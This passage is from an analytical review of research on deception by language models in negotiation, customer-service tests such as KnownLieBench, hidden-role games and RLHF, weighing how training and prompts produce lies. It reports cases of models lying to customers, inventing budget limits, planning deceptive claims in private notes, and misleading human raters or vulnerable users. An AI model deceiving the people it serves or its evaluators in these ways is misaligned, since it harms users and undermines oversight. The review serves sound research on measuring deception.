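The published transcripts raise doubts about what the judge was rating. In one scenario, the buyer's limit for a bag of salt is $6.17 and the seller's is $4.52. The untrained seller asks for $5.50 and writes that it is happy to offer a fair price. After joint training with CISPO, the seller asks for $7.00 and writes that it wants "a fair price that benefits both parties". The judge gave the untrained seller a 2 and the trained seller a 0, the score for an outright lie about the seller's limit.

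The second seller's opening message contains no claim about its limit. The negotiation lasted two rounds, so the seller might have lied in its next message, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the trained model's language as bland and say the problem lies in its offers. Most likely, the judge saw a $7.00 request next to a $4.52 limit and counted the request as dishonest. In that case, the score would partly measure how hard the model bargains. A high opening price may well mislead the buyer, as a bet on a weak hand does, but it isn't a lie in the sense used here.

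The experimenters could test this by attaching the trained model's offers to the untrained model's messages and having the judge score the result. If the honesty score falls about as much as before, it depends mostly on prices.

Results from untrained models also give a reason to suspect that training for profit worked by changing the offers. Before any training, the researchers ran the game with five other language models, whose average honesty scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.81, below the neutral 2. (Qwen3-8B wasn't among them, so these figures don't give its starting point.) Yet low honesty didn't bring high profits. According to game theory, a player who knew both limits should have taken most of the gap between them when facing one who didn't. It took only 28% to 42%, because it kept conceding toward the ambitious prices that the less informed player named. If misleading messages weren't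 earning much, training could raise profit more by changing the offers.

Profit may still teach a model to lie in words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from Amazon listings. Its reward was again its share of the gap between the two limits. The model scored zero if it walked away and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The seller was a fixed copy of the same model, and the program stopped it from selling below cost.

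Training went through four stages:

1. For the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. The untrained model had opened close to its budget.
2. It then became so stubborn that negotiations dragged on and many failed.
3. From about round 20, it raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals.
4. From round 30 to round 60, its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion.

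The model's average reward on products it hadn't seen rose from 0.01 to 0.77. The best untrained model in the comparison, a version of GPT-5.4, scored 0.40. The share of negotiations in which the buyer overspent fell from about 10% to 0.1%.

In a sample negotiation, the model plays a buyer with a budget of $56. The untrained model offers $50 and then immediately $56. The trained one offers $10, then $25, then $30, writes, "I can go no higher," and gets the product for $30. Its instructions gave it a budget $26 higher than that, so the claim is a lie by this report's definition. The model's private notes describe the message as a way of applying pressure.

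One transcript can't show how common such lies became. The reward punished the buyer for exceeding its budget but not for misstating it, and the main results don't include a measure of honesty. Honesty is unusually easy to measure in this setting, because a program could compare statements such as "this is my maximum" with the buyer's known budget, without a judge's opinion. Repeating the comparison at each stage of training would also show whether the persuasion in the fourth stage consisted largely of invented limits.

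### Lies about something the model knows

A false statement from a language model may be an honest mistake, so *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* first tests what the model knows. The paper introduced its test, KnownLieBench, in August 2026. The test puts a model in the role of a customer-service agent in one of eight settings, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. The written policy entitles the customer to what they want in 64 of the 112 cases, and the company is right to refuse in the other 48.

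Each case runs as follows:

1. The model reads the policy and the customer's record and says what the customer is entitled to. No customer is present and nothing is at stake.
2. The model receives a private note. In the main condition, the note describes a business goal that conflicts with the customer's entitlement, but doesn't tell the model to lie.
3. The model chats with a simulated customer for up to ten turns, then takes a final action, such as refunding a card or issuing store credit.
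4. GPT-5.1 looks for a false claim by the agent and has to quote it. A program checks that the quotation appears in the agent's own messages.

The lying rate counts only cases where the customer was in the right and the model had said so in the first step. Two people independently labelled 60 dialogues, and the judge agreed with their settled labels 93% of the time. In a control condition, where the note only asks the agent to follow the policy, no model with published control results lied in more than 2.1% of cases.

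The private note is more forceful than the word "incentive" suggests. In the refund setting, the agent's instruction is to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". An honest agent could still try to talk the customer into store credit, but it can't simply obey. The test therefore measures what a model does when its instructions conflict with the truth, more than whether it would think of cheating a customer by itself.

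Under the business goal, the eighteen models tested lied in about a quarter of cases on average. Six lied in fewer than 5% of cases, including three that never lied, while eleven lied in more than 20%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied most often, in 52% to 54% of cases depending on how trusting the customer was, and the small Llama-3.1-8B lied nearly as often, in 47% to 50%. When the note explicitly told the agents to deceive the customer, the average rose to 69%, though a few models still almost never lied.

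The first step checks only whether the model knows about the entitlement, so it doesn't cover other lies, such as an invented fee or deadline. In about a third of the cases where the agent lied under the business goal, it did tell the customer at some point about the option they were entitled to. Excluding these cases lowers the average for the 15 models with saved transcripts from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then used the test to train Llama-3.1-8B towards either the outcome the company wanted or the outcome the customer was entitled to. They tried three methods: training the model to copy the best of several dialogues, training on pairs of better and worse dialogues, and reward learning on new dialogues. For the first two methods, they also ran a version that selected dialogues by whether the judge had found a lie, instead of by the outcome. The table gives lying rates on new cases under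 the business goal.

| Method | Selected by | Before training | Trained for the company | Trained for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best dialogues | Outcome | 51% | 52% | 40% |
| Pairs of dialogues | Outcome | 51% | 50% | 45% |
| Reward learning | Outcome | 51% | 53% | 49% |
| Copying the best dialogues | Judge's lie label | 47% | 52% | 45% |
| Pairs of dialogues | Judge's lie label | 47% | 55% | 46% |

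Of these changes, only the drop from 51% to 40%, when the model copied dialogues that ended well for the customer, is clearly larger than chance. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, the rate moved in the expected directions, rising from 21% to 23–25% or falling to 17–18%, but there were too few dialogues to establish anything.

The table is weak evidence that training for a company's benefit doesn't make models lie, as its fourth row shows. There, the training for the company favoured dialogues in which the judge had found a lie. A model that copied such dialogues well should lie nearly every time, yet the lying rate rose by only five points, which could be chance. Since training directly on lies barely changed the rate, the same training could hardly have revealed a subtler effect of rewarding company outcomes. The researchers say they didn't tune their training, and they warn against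 reading the null results as proof that lying can't increase.

The company's side also had far fewer successful dialogues to learn from. In the untrained model's dialogues, 10% ended the way the company wanted, compared with 49% that ended with the customer getting what they were entitled to. The judge found lies in about 30% of these starting dialogues, so most of those with lies must have ended without the rewarded outcome.

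In one comparison, training made the model's lies succeed more often. In the control condition, the share that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77% after the model learned to copy dialogues selected by the judge's label. The rise was almost identical whether the selection favoured lies or honesty, so practice with customer dialogues explains it better than a reward for lying does.

### Winning votes and contracts

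In hidden-role games, one side has to deceive the other. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models on six such games, including *Werewolf*, *Avalon* and *Secret Hitler*. The model being trained played one seat, sometimes on the innocent side and sometimes on the guilty one, against models that didn't learn. It scored 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

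Rewarding the models for the final win or loss taught them surprisingly little. In *Avalon*, the average reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39, but its mean over all of training was only 0.25. In *Werewolf*, it peaked at 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. Results were best in *Secret Hitler*, where the reward averaged about 0.61. A game contains many messages and votes by several players, and a single result at the end gives almost no information about which message helped.

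The Assassin in *Avalon* was an exception. The Assassin's side can still win at the end of the game if the Assassin correctly names the player who is Merlin. A model trained only in this role won steadily more often without lying more elaborately. Its messages got shorter as it learned to agree briefly with everybody and focus on the final guess.

The researchers got clearer results when they rewarded a specific kind of influence. In *One Night Werewolf*, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's team does. They rewarded the Minion when other players voted for an innocent player it had picked instead of the Werewolf. Over training, the share of votes for the Minion's target rose by 29 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 12 for a Qwen model of the same size, and 2 to 6 for three others. The win rate of the DeepSeek model's team also rose by 48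 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as social influence and give no lying rate. But a Minion who knows the truth and gets people to vote for the wrong person is misleading them for its own benefit. Training therefore directly rewarded successful deception, and all five models learned at least a little of it. Counting their false accusations before and after training would show whether they lied more often or just more convincingly.

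A model can also change its behaviour between games without changes to its network. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own real costs and abilities, but the client saw only the agents' claims. After a session, the agent read the record, wrote down what it had learned, and revised its own instructions. GPT-4o played the client and also checked the agents' claims against the facts.

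The agents in the main comparison received no instructions about deception. On average, six models won 6% of contracts before revising their instructions and 37% afterwards. The share of their turns containing something deceptive rose from 48% to 63%. Both figures rose for every model. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose only from 88% to 94%, because it was already close to 100%.

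Reward learning can't explain this, since no training took place. The model read that it had lost, worked out what might win, and instructed itself to do it. In runs without moral guidance, the notes show an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of Gemini's turns and 60% of Qwen's. This process is closer to planning, except that the model uses its general knowledge of sales pitches instead of a simulator.

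Ying and colleagues go further and call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals with a different strategy can't displace. Their agents revised their instructions only once, which is far too few times to support that claim. Agents guided toward honesty could also win. Gemini won every contract under this guidance, with deception in only about 40% of its turns. But Gemini and Kimi each made over five distinct deceptive claims per session with the guidance, compared with fewer than four without it. The researchers interpret these counts as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. However, they define the figure as a count of falsehoods, so the agents seem to have made more false claims in fewer turns.

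A useful comparison would be agents that revised their instructions after sessions without a winner. If their claims also became more inflated, rewriting a sales pitch would be enough to explain the increase, and competition would have less to do with it.

### Rewarding honesty

Rewards can penalize deception as well as encourage it. Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception by comparing what the listener ends up believing with the truth, and they also used this measure as a training signal. They applied it to whole conversations because a buyer can reach a false conclusion from several remarks that look harmless individually.

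They represent the truth as a list of facts, such as whether a house has a garage. For each fact, the speaker can tell the truth, lie or say nothing, and a trusting listener updates its beliefs. The penalty grows with the distance between those beliefs and the facts, so it can detect when a speaker misleads without saying anything false. KnownLieBench would miss this because it requires a quotable false claim.

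Abdulhai and colleagues report that the trained model was 77.6% less deceptive than other models trained to follow instructions. That is a large effect, but it is a difference between models, so it isn't directly comparable to the before-and-after drop from 51% to 40% in KnownLieBench. A model trained against a measure of deception can also learn to score well on it while still deceiving people. A good check would be to ask human listeners, instead of a language model, what they believed after talking to the trained model.

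### Why the results differ

The studies trained models on different signals and counted different things.

| Study | What the training or revision favoured | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Share of the profit | Judge's honesty score, 0 to 4 | Down 0.35 to 0.72 when only the trained player knew both limits |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of the profit, with a penalty for overspending | Reward only | 0.01 to 0.77, with a false claim about the budget in a sample dialogue |
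| KnownLieBench | The company's preferred outcome | False claims in cases the model understood | 51% to between 50% and 53% |
| KnownLieBench | The customer's entitlement | The same | 51% to between 40% and 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Votes against an innocent player | Votes that hit the target | Up 2 to 29 points |
| Ying and colleagues | Winning contracts, through revised instructions | Turns with deceptive content | 48% to 63% |
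| Abdulhai and colleagues | Accurate beliefs in the listener | Deceptiveness | 77.6% below other models |

The most important difference is probably how often deception was rewarded. In the Edinburgh game, every cent counted toward the reward, so a slightly more aggressive offer immediately earned slightly more. The Minion's reward required misdirection, so successful deception was always rewarded. In KnownLieBench, most lies earned the company-trained model nothing, so training couldn't strengthen the habit of lying.

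The scale of training also differed greatly. A single training step in the Edinburgh study used 1,024 negotiations. Reward learning in KnownLieBench lasted 50 steps, with a batch size of four and four attempts at each prompt. Even if each batch held four prompts, the whole run used 800 dialogues, fewer than one step of the Edinburgh study.

KnownLieBench also penalized the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, with a coefficient of 0.04 in reward learning, compared with 0.001 in Edinburgh. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the rewards differ. But in the formula that combines a starting model with a reward, a coefficient 40 times larger makes the same gain in reward count for one-fortieth as much in the exponent. The KnownLieBench model trained for so few steps, however, that it probably never drifted far enough for the penalty to matter much.

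The starting rate explains less than it might seem to, because under the same formula a given reward changes the lying rate most when a model already lies about half the time. Doubling the odds of a lie raises a rate of 51% to 68%, but a rate of 2% to only 4%. KnownLieBench therefore had a good chance of detecting an effect if its training had been strong enough. A starting rate near the top of the scale does make changes look smaller. In the contract experiment, the share of sessions with a falsehood rose by only five percentage points and the share of deceptive turns by 15, although the odds roughly doubled in both cases.

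The studies also differ in what they count as deception. The strongest evidence that a profit reward lowers honesty relies on a judge who may have been scoring prices, and the experiment with the strictest measure of lying used the weakest training. Their findings don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. An experiment that combined training on the Edinburgh scale with KnownLieBench's check on what the model knows could settle much of the disagreement.

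There is strong evidence that training language models for profit makes them bargain harder. Some of this training probably also makes false statements more common, since a lie such as "I can go no higher" carries no penalty and can help close a deal. But no study covered here has shown a large rise in verified lies from a reward for profit or victory alone. The 2017 bargaining experiments left the same question open.

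### Rewards for human approval

In the experiments on profit and victory, a program could calculate the reward from a price or a result. Language models also learn from people's opinions of their answers, and people can be fooled. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that optimising for human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also from 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues found that such training can teach a model to manipulate vulnerable users. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* cites both papers as evidence that models can learn deception.

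Training could increase deception without anyone intending it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model can't solve a problem. Raters approve 20% of the time if it admits this, but 50% of the time if it gives a polished wrong answer, because they miss half of the errors. The polished answer therefore earns a higher reward on average. If raters caught nine errors in ten, they would approve only 10% of wrong answers, and admitting ignorance would earn more. The same reward can therefore encourage honesty or deception, depending on how well raters check the answers.

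In KnownLieBench, lies by the 11 models that lied most succeeded about 18% of the time with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. The models lied about equally often to both groups. They had no direct information about a customer's level of trust, and the experiment didn't train them on customers' reactions. If it had, lies to trusting customers would have been rewarded about three times as often, and a model that could tell the two groups apart would have had an incentive to treat them differently. That would resemble the pattern Williams and colleagues found with vulnerable users.

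Later work makes it hard to claim that training on approval always increases deception. In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues reported deceptive behaviour in 26% of dialogue turns for eight models with ordinary instructions, and an average rate of 43% for models trained with RLHF. The 43% surprised them, because companies rely on RLHF to make models safer. But that figure doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, and when they compared two Llama models before and after the training, the results were mixed.

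The 2026 results from KnownLieBench support the same conclusion. All 18 models tested had some form of post-training, and their lying rates under the business goal ranged from zero to more than half. Post-training can evidently produce a model that stays honest under this kind of pressure, but the companies' methods differ in too many ways for the results to show which part was responsible.

None of these later comparisons changed only the approval reward. An experiment could do so by training one model twice on the same questions, once with raters who have the correct answers and once with raters who don't. If the second version gave more false answers to questions it could answer correctly in a neutral test, the raters' mistakes would be the cause.

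## Released language models observed in games of deception

In most experiments with language models in games of deception, researchers don't train the model for the game. They give a finished model the rules and its secret role, then record its statements. These experiments are cheap enough to cover thousands of games, and they give a fairly good picture of how released models behave, but much less evidence of why they behave that way.

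### Vague or false in *Among Us*

In *Among Us*, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who secretly kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of a text version, with Meta's Llama 3.2 as every player.

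Gemini, Google's language model, sorted deceptive speech into three kinds. Falsification is a false statement, concealment leaves out something relevant, and equivocation misleads through vagueness while staying technically true. One example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances and falsification only 2.2%. On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 73% of the time.

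No kind of deception predicted which side won. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger take as a sign that impostors become more evasive under suspicion. But each ejection follows a discussion, so games with more ejections also contain more talk of every kind.

They suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but tolerates vagueness. This is plausible, but they had no version of the model without safety training for comparison. Their labels may also exaggerate the amount of deception. They describe no category for honest statements, and they report results for crewmates as well as impostors. Crewmates have no secret role to hide, so some of the equivocation is probably ordinary vagueness.

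Another *Among Us* study found almost the opposite. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the game in the 3D world of *Minecraft*, where impostors can also deceive by moving, for example by pretending to work on a task. In 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, they counted about 4,500 instances of verbal deception, of which about 92% were falsifications and just over 1% were equivocations.

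The two studies used different models and also distinguished lying from vagueness differently. Ahn and colleagues count counter-accusations as falsification, and these make up 39% of that category. An impostor's claim that Red is acting strangely might count as equivocation in one study and as a lie in the other. Applying both sets of labels to the same transcripts would show how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

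### Mafia games between models and between people

*Mafia*, also known as *Werewolf*, has a similar structure. The mafia kill someone each night, and by day everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 games between copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with two mafia among ten players, and compared them with 28 games between people recruited on Mechanical Turk.

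To measure deception, the researchers gave the transcripts, without the players' roles, to another OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, and asked it to name the two mafia players. The table shows how often it named at least one correctly.

| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
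| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| Average | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do. They describe the result as consistent across days, although it reverses on day 4, which has few games. The average gap is six percentage points, or about four after subtracting what random guessing would achieve. The averages also count the same game up to four times. Even if all 198 readings were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

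Games between models also had much longer transcripts, averaging about 29,500 words compared with about 430 for games between people. Kao and colleagues argue that the length didn't impair the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days of a game. But later days also bring new votes and deaths, so accuracy could rise even if the extra words made the clues harder to find. Nobody tested whether human players would find GPT-4o's mafia equally hard to catch.

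A mafia player could also be hard to catch because it says mostly true and unremarkable things. Kao and colleagues would count even these as lies, because they define everything a mafia player says as a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which assembles *Werewolf* statements for testing deception detectors, labels the speaker's role and the truth of the statement separately. It includes 1,673 statements by werewolves and their allies in which a judge found nothing false. This count doesn't show how often they make such statements, because the collection holds equal numbers of each kind of statement.

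### Deceiving, disclosing and detecting

A mafia player's success also depends on the other players. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) tried to separate the players' contributions with a four-player game called Mini-Mafia. The game has one night, when the mafioso kills one of the two villagers and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then speak twice each and vote. The mafioso has to deceive, the detective has to disclose what it knows, and the remaining villager has to work out which of them to believe.

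Costa and Vicente give each model a score for each role and predict the result with

log odds of a mafia win = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's score for deceiving, d is the detective's score for disclosing, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If m is one point below d and v is 1, the odds of a mafia win are e⁻¹, or about 0.37, which is a probability of 27%. A more sensitive villager, with v at 2, lowers it to 12%. If v is zero, the villager votes at random and the mafia wins half the time.

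Ten models were tested in 14,000 games. For combinations of models not used to fit it, the formula's error was 76.6% lower than that of a constant prediction. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with 85.7% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 did little better than chance. As detective, GPT-5 Mini almost always used the first round to reveal what it knew, but in 70% of its games in that role, Llama 3.1 8B never did so at all.

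How often DeepSeek V3.1 won as the mafioso depended on its listeners. It won 58 of 100 games when GPT-4.1 Mini played both other survivors, but only 20 when Grok 3 Mini did. Its raw win rate would therefore be a poor measure of how well it deceives.

Even the separate deception score is based on whether the model wins, not whether it lies. In one game, the detective correctly accused a mafioso played by Mistral 7B, a small model. Mistral responded by describing a dream about a red rose and a moonlit grave. The vote still ended in a three-way tie, and Mistral lost only on the random tie-break. If the tie-break had gone the other way, the win would have counted toward its deception score.

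### Public matches

Public tournaments have the same problem. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* covers a *Werewolf* tournament among seven models, in which each pair played ten matches and GPT-5 came first. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in another *Werewolf* ranking, evaluated on 22 January 2026. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, runs that competition with Kaggle.

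Kelly credits the two models with noticing when other players' votes didn't match their claims, which helps detect deception. An overall ranking can't show whether they were as good at deceiving, so Foaster's separate ratings for wolves and villagers are more useful.

Kelly also announced a tournament in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game Libratus played. The final standings would show which model won the most chips, but not how often each one bluffed. Researchers could get that from the individual hands and compare each model's bluffs with a computed equilibrium.

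*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play *Diplomacy* with messages. To study promises, its developers followed each model through eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another checked them against the next set of orders. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about twice as many promises to attack as the other models, while Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 favoured promises of neutrality.

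The models most often broke promises to support or attack. These promises require a particular order on the next move, so a confused model could break them more easily than a promise to stay away. The second judge also counted failures to act as broken promises. As with Cicero, the rate of broken promises can't show whether a model ever meant to keep them.

### Deceiving because the prompt says so

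All these models learned from human text and then went through post-training, and many can reason in writing before they respond. Any of the routes to deception could therefore have contributed to a lie. But the experimenter may have told the model to deceive, and this simpler explanation should be ruled out first.

The main Mini-Mafia prompt lists deception as one way to win and states that the mafia try to mislead the town. *WOLF* (2025), another *Werewolf* test, requires werewolves to conceal their identities and mislead others, yet claims that "deception emerges naturally from role incentives". A model could deceive in these games just by following instructions, without any tendency to deceive for its own advantage.

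Instructions can make models more deceptive. When Ying and colleagues explicitly allowed deception in single-round bidding for contracts, GPT-5's deception density score rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but the model didn't win more often. Abdulhai and colleagues found that telling models to deceive made them up to 31% more deceptive than their baseline. In both studies the models also deceived without being told to, so instructions can't fully explain the deception.

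Costa and Vicente tried replacing their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one that says only that the model is playing *Mafia* and with whom. In a published game with this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 kills Charlie, then says that it can't believe Charlie is dead and asks who could have done it. The short prompt doesn't mention deception, but the model's private memory still includes its role, "the mafioso". Any model trained on text about *Mafia* has learned what that player is supposed to do, so giving it the role in effect instructs it to deceive.

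The models' ranking as deceivers correlated only moderately (0.5 ± 0.2) with their ranking under the long prompt. How deceptive a model seems may therefore depend considerably on how the experimenter words the task. Costa and Vicente compared the models' relative success, so the test doesn't show whether the models told fewer lies.

Ahn and colleagues gave some language models playing impostors only the rules and their role, and gave others a list of deceptive tactics with worked examples. The list made no significant difference to how often impostors won. Impostors without it more often killed when there were no witnesses and left bodies unreported. Models evidently don't need detailed coaching to play this way, though these were still told their role.

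*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) comes closer to separating the role from the instruction. In the study, six models spoke at each of 200 moments from Chinese *Werewolf* games under three conditions: as a villager told to speak normally, as a wolf told to speak like a villager, and as a wolf told to avoid suspicion. The paper acknowledges that the role and the goal change together. A fourth condition, with a wolf told only to speak normally, would help to separate them.

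A stricter test would also replace the familiar game with an invented one that uses new names and gives players points if the others don't vote for them. If the model still made false statements about what it had done, neither an instruction nor a well-known role could easily explain them.

### Plans written in private

Once the experimenter has removed the instruction to deceive, a model's private reasoning can help explain why it lies. Foaster recorded the models' private reasoning and public statements in its tournament. In one game, Kimi-K2 played a wolf called Hugo and mentioned that the wolves had targeted Alice. Only the wolves and the Witch, a villager who can save a victim, could have known this. When Alice challenged him, Hugo claimed to be the Witch and said he had saved her.

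The model wrote in its private notes, "This is my only play to survive." It expected the real Witch to keep quiet for fear of exposure, and planned to accuse her of trying to save herself if she spoke up. The claim was a lie because it contradicted the model's own inputs. The notes are much better evidence of planning than the false claim alone, because in them the model explained the claim's purpose and considered how another player might respond.

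These observations don't show where the model learned to plan like this. It could have learned the tactic from people discussing *Werewolf*, or reward learning could have made it better at working out such tactics. Researchers also can't switch off the planning, as they could in Facebook's bargaining agents, because the same language model wrote both the plan and the lie.

A model's reasoning can also show that an apparently strategic move was a mistake. In a trial by Kao and colleagues, a mafia player called Finley had to choose a victim at night but wrote that it was taking part in the daytime vote. It picked Kennedy because he seemed suspicious, as an innocent player would. The researchers then reworded the prompt to make the two phases clearer.

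The reason a model writes for a message may not be what caused it. In Mini-Mafia, the model writes its public message first and may add its reasoning afterwards. When it does, that reasoning can't have produced the message and may have been made up to fit it. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) prompts a *Werewolf* agent for its private thoughts and tells it that these can involve deception or misdirection. If the agent then writes about deceiving someone, it may only be following the prompt.

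Even when the plan comes before the lie and nobody has asked for deception, the model might have told the same lie without writing the plan. An experimenter could check this by, for example, replacing Hugo's notes with a plan to admit the slip and then letting the model speak. If the model still claimed to be the Witch in most repetitions, the written plan probably wasn't necessary for the lie.

### Changing the payoffs and comparing related models

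*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) changes the incentives for deception by adding a Jester, whose exile makes the villagers lose. The rules include a warning that someone who looks too suspicious may be the Jester trying to get voted out. A wolf usually wants to avoid suspicion, while a Jester wants to attract it, so a model that adapts to its incentives should speak quite differently in the two roles.

However, the role's name and description change along with the payoff, so a model could simply be imitating a typical Jester. A cleaner test would keep the impostor's role and change only the points it gets for surviving a vote. If the model denied the killing just as often when survival earned no points, the denials would probably come from the role or from habit. If it denied the killing less often, it would be responding to the stated payoff, though that too could be imitation.

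Comparing models from the same family can also suggest what to investigate. Ahn and colleagues had each model play 96 games as the impostors in the *Minecraft* version of *Among Us*.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Games won as impostors | 47% | 71% |
| Falsification, as a share of deceptive acts | 51% | 29% |
| Camouflage, such as faking a task | 15% | 40% |

The newer model won more often and relied less on false statements. This is evidence against the idea that better players must lie more, but it is unclear why the style of deception changed, because developers can change the training text, model size and post-training all at once. The share of false statements could also have fallen only because other kinds of deception became more common.

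Two versions of Kimi-K2 show that style can change without much effect on success. Foaster describes the older one as a bold bluffer and the newer one as readier to sacrifice its partner, but their ratings as wolves were almost the same, at 1168 and 1172. The descriptions draw on selected games, so they are weaker evidence than counts of each tactic would be.

### The experiment that would separate the routes

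A developer that had kept the intermediate versions of a model could run a much better test by having three versions play the same game: one trained only to predict text, one that had also been trained to imitate example conversations, and one that had then gone through reward learning. Each would play with and without time to reason before speaking. The opponents, roles and prompt would stay the same, and the prompt wouldn't ask for deception.

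| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The text-only version lies as often as the final one | The model copied lying from its original training text |
| Lying increases after the example conversations | The examples taught or encouraged it |
| Lying increases after reward learning, even without reasoning | Reward learning made it more common |
| Lying increases only when the model reasons first | Planning during play contributes |

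If reasoning increased lying only in the version trained by reward, both reasoning and reward training would have contributed. The developer would also need to check that the versions understood the game. A model trained only on text may not follow instructions, so the experimenter might have to give it part of a game transcript to continue. It could copy any lies in that transcript, so all the versions should see the same one.

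The experiment would need about 400 independent statements per version to reliably distinguish a lying rate of 40% from one of 50%. The real number would be higher because statements from the same game aren't independent.

Some studies have tried parts of this comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues' before-and-after comparison of Llama models did not separate the effects of example conversations from those of rewards. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* started from a model that had already gone through post-training.

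Ahn and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of planning. Some impostors formed a long-term strategy before choosing each step, while others just chose one step at a time. The same two language models played in both conditions. The impostors with a long-term strategy made substantially more false statements, including invented eyewitness reports and accusations that backed up their partner's. They also won about nine percentage points more often, although this difference could be due to chance.

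This suggests that planning during play can increase lying in a released model. But the strategy also guided the impostors' movements and kills, which could have changed how many meetings they survived to attend. Counting false statements per turn of speech would show whether they lied more often when they spoke or just had more chances to speak.
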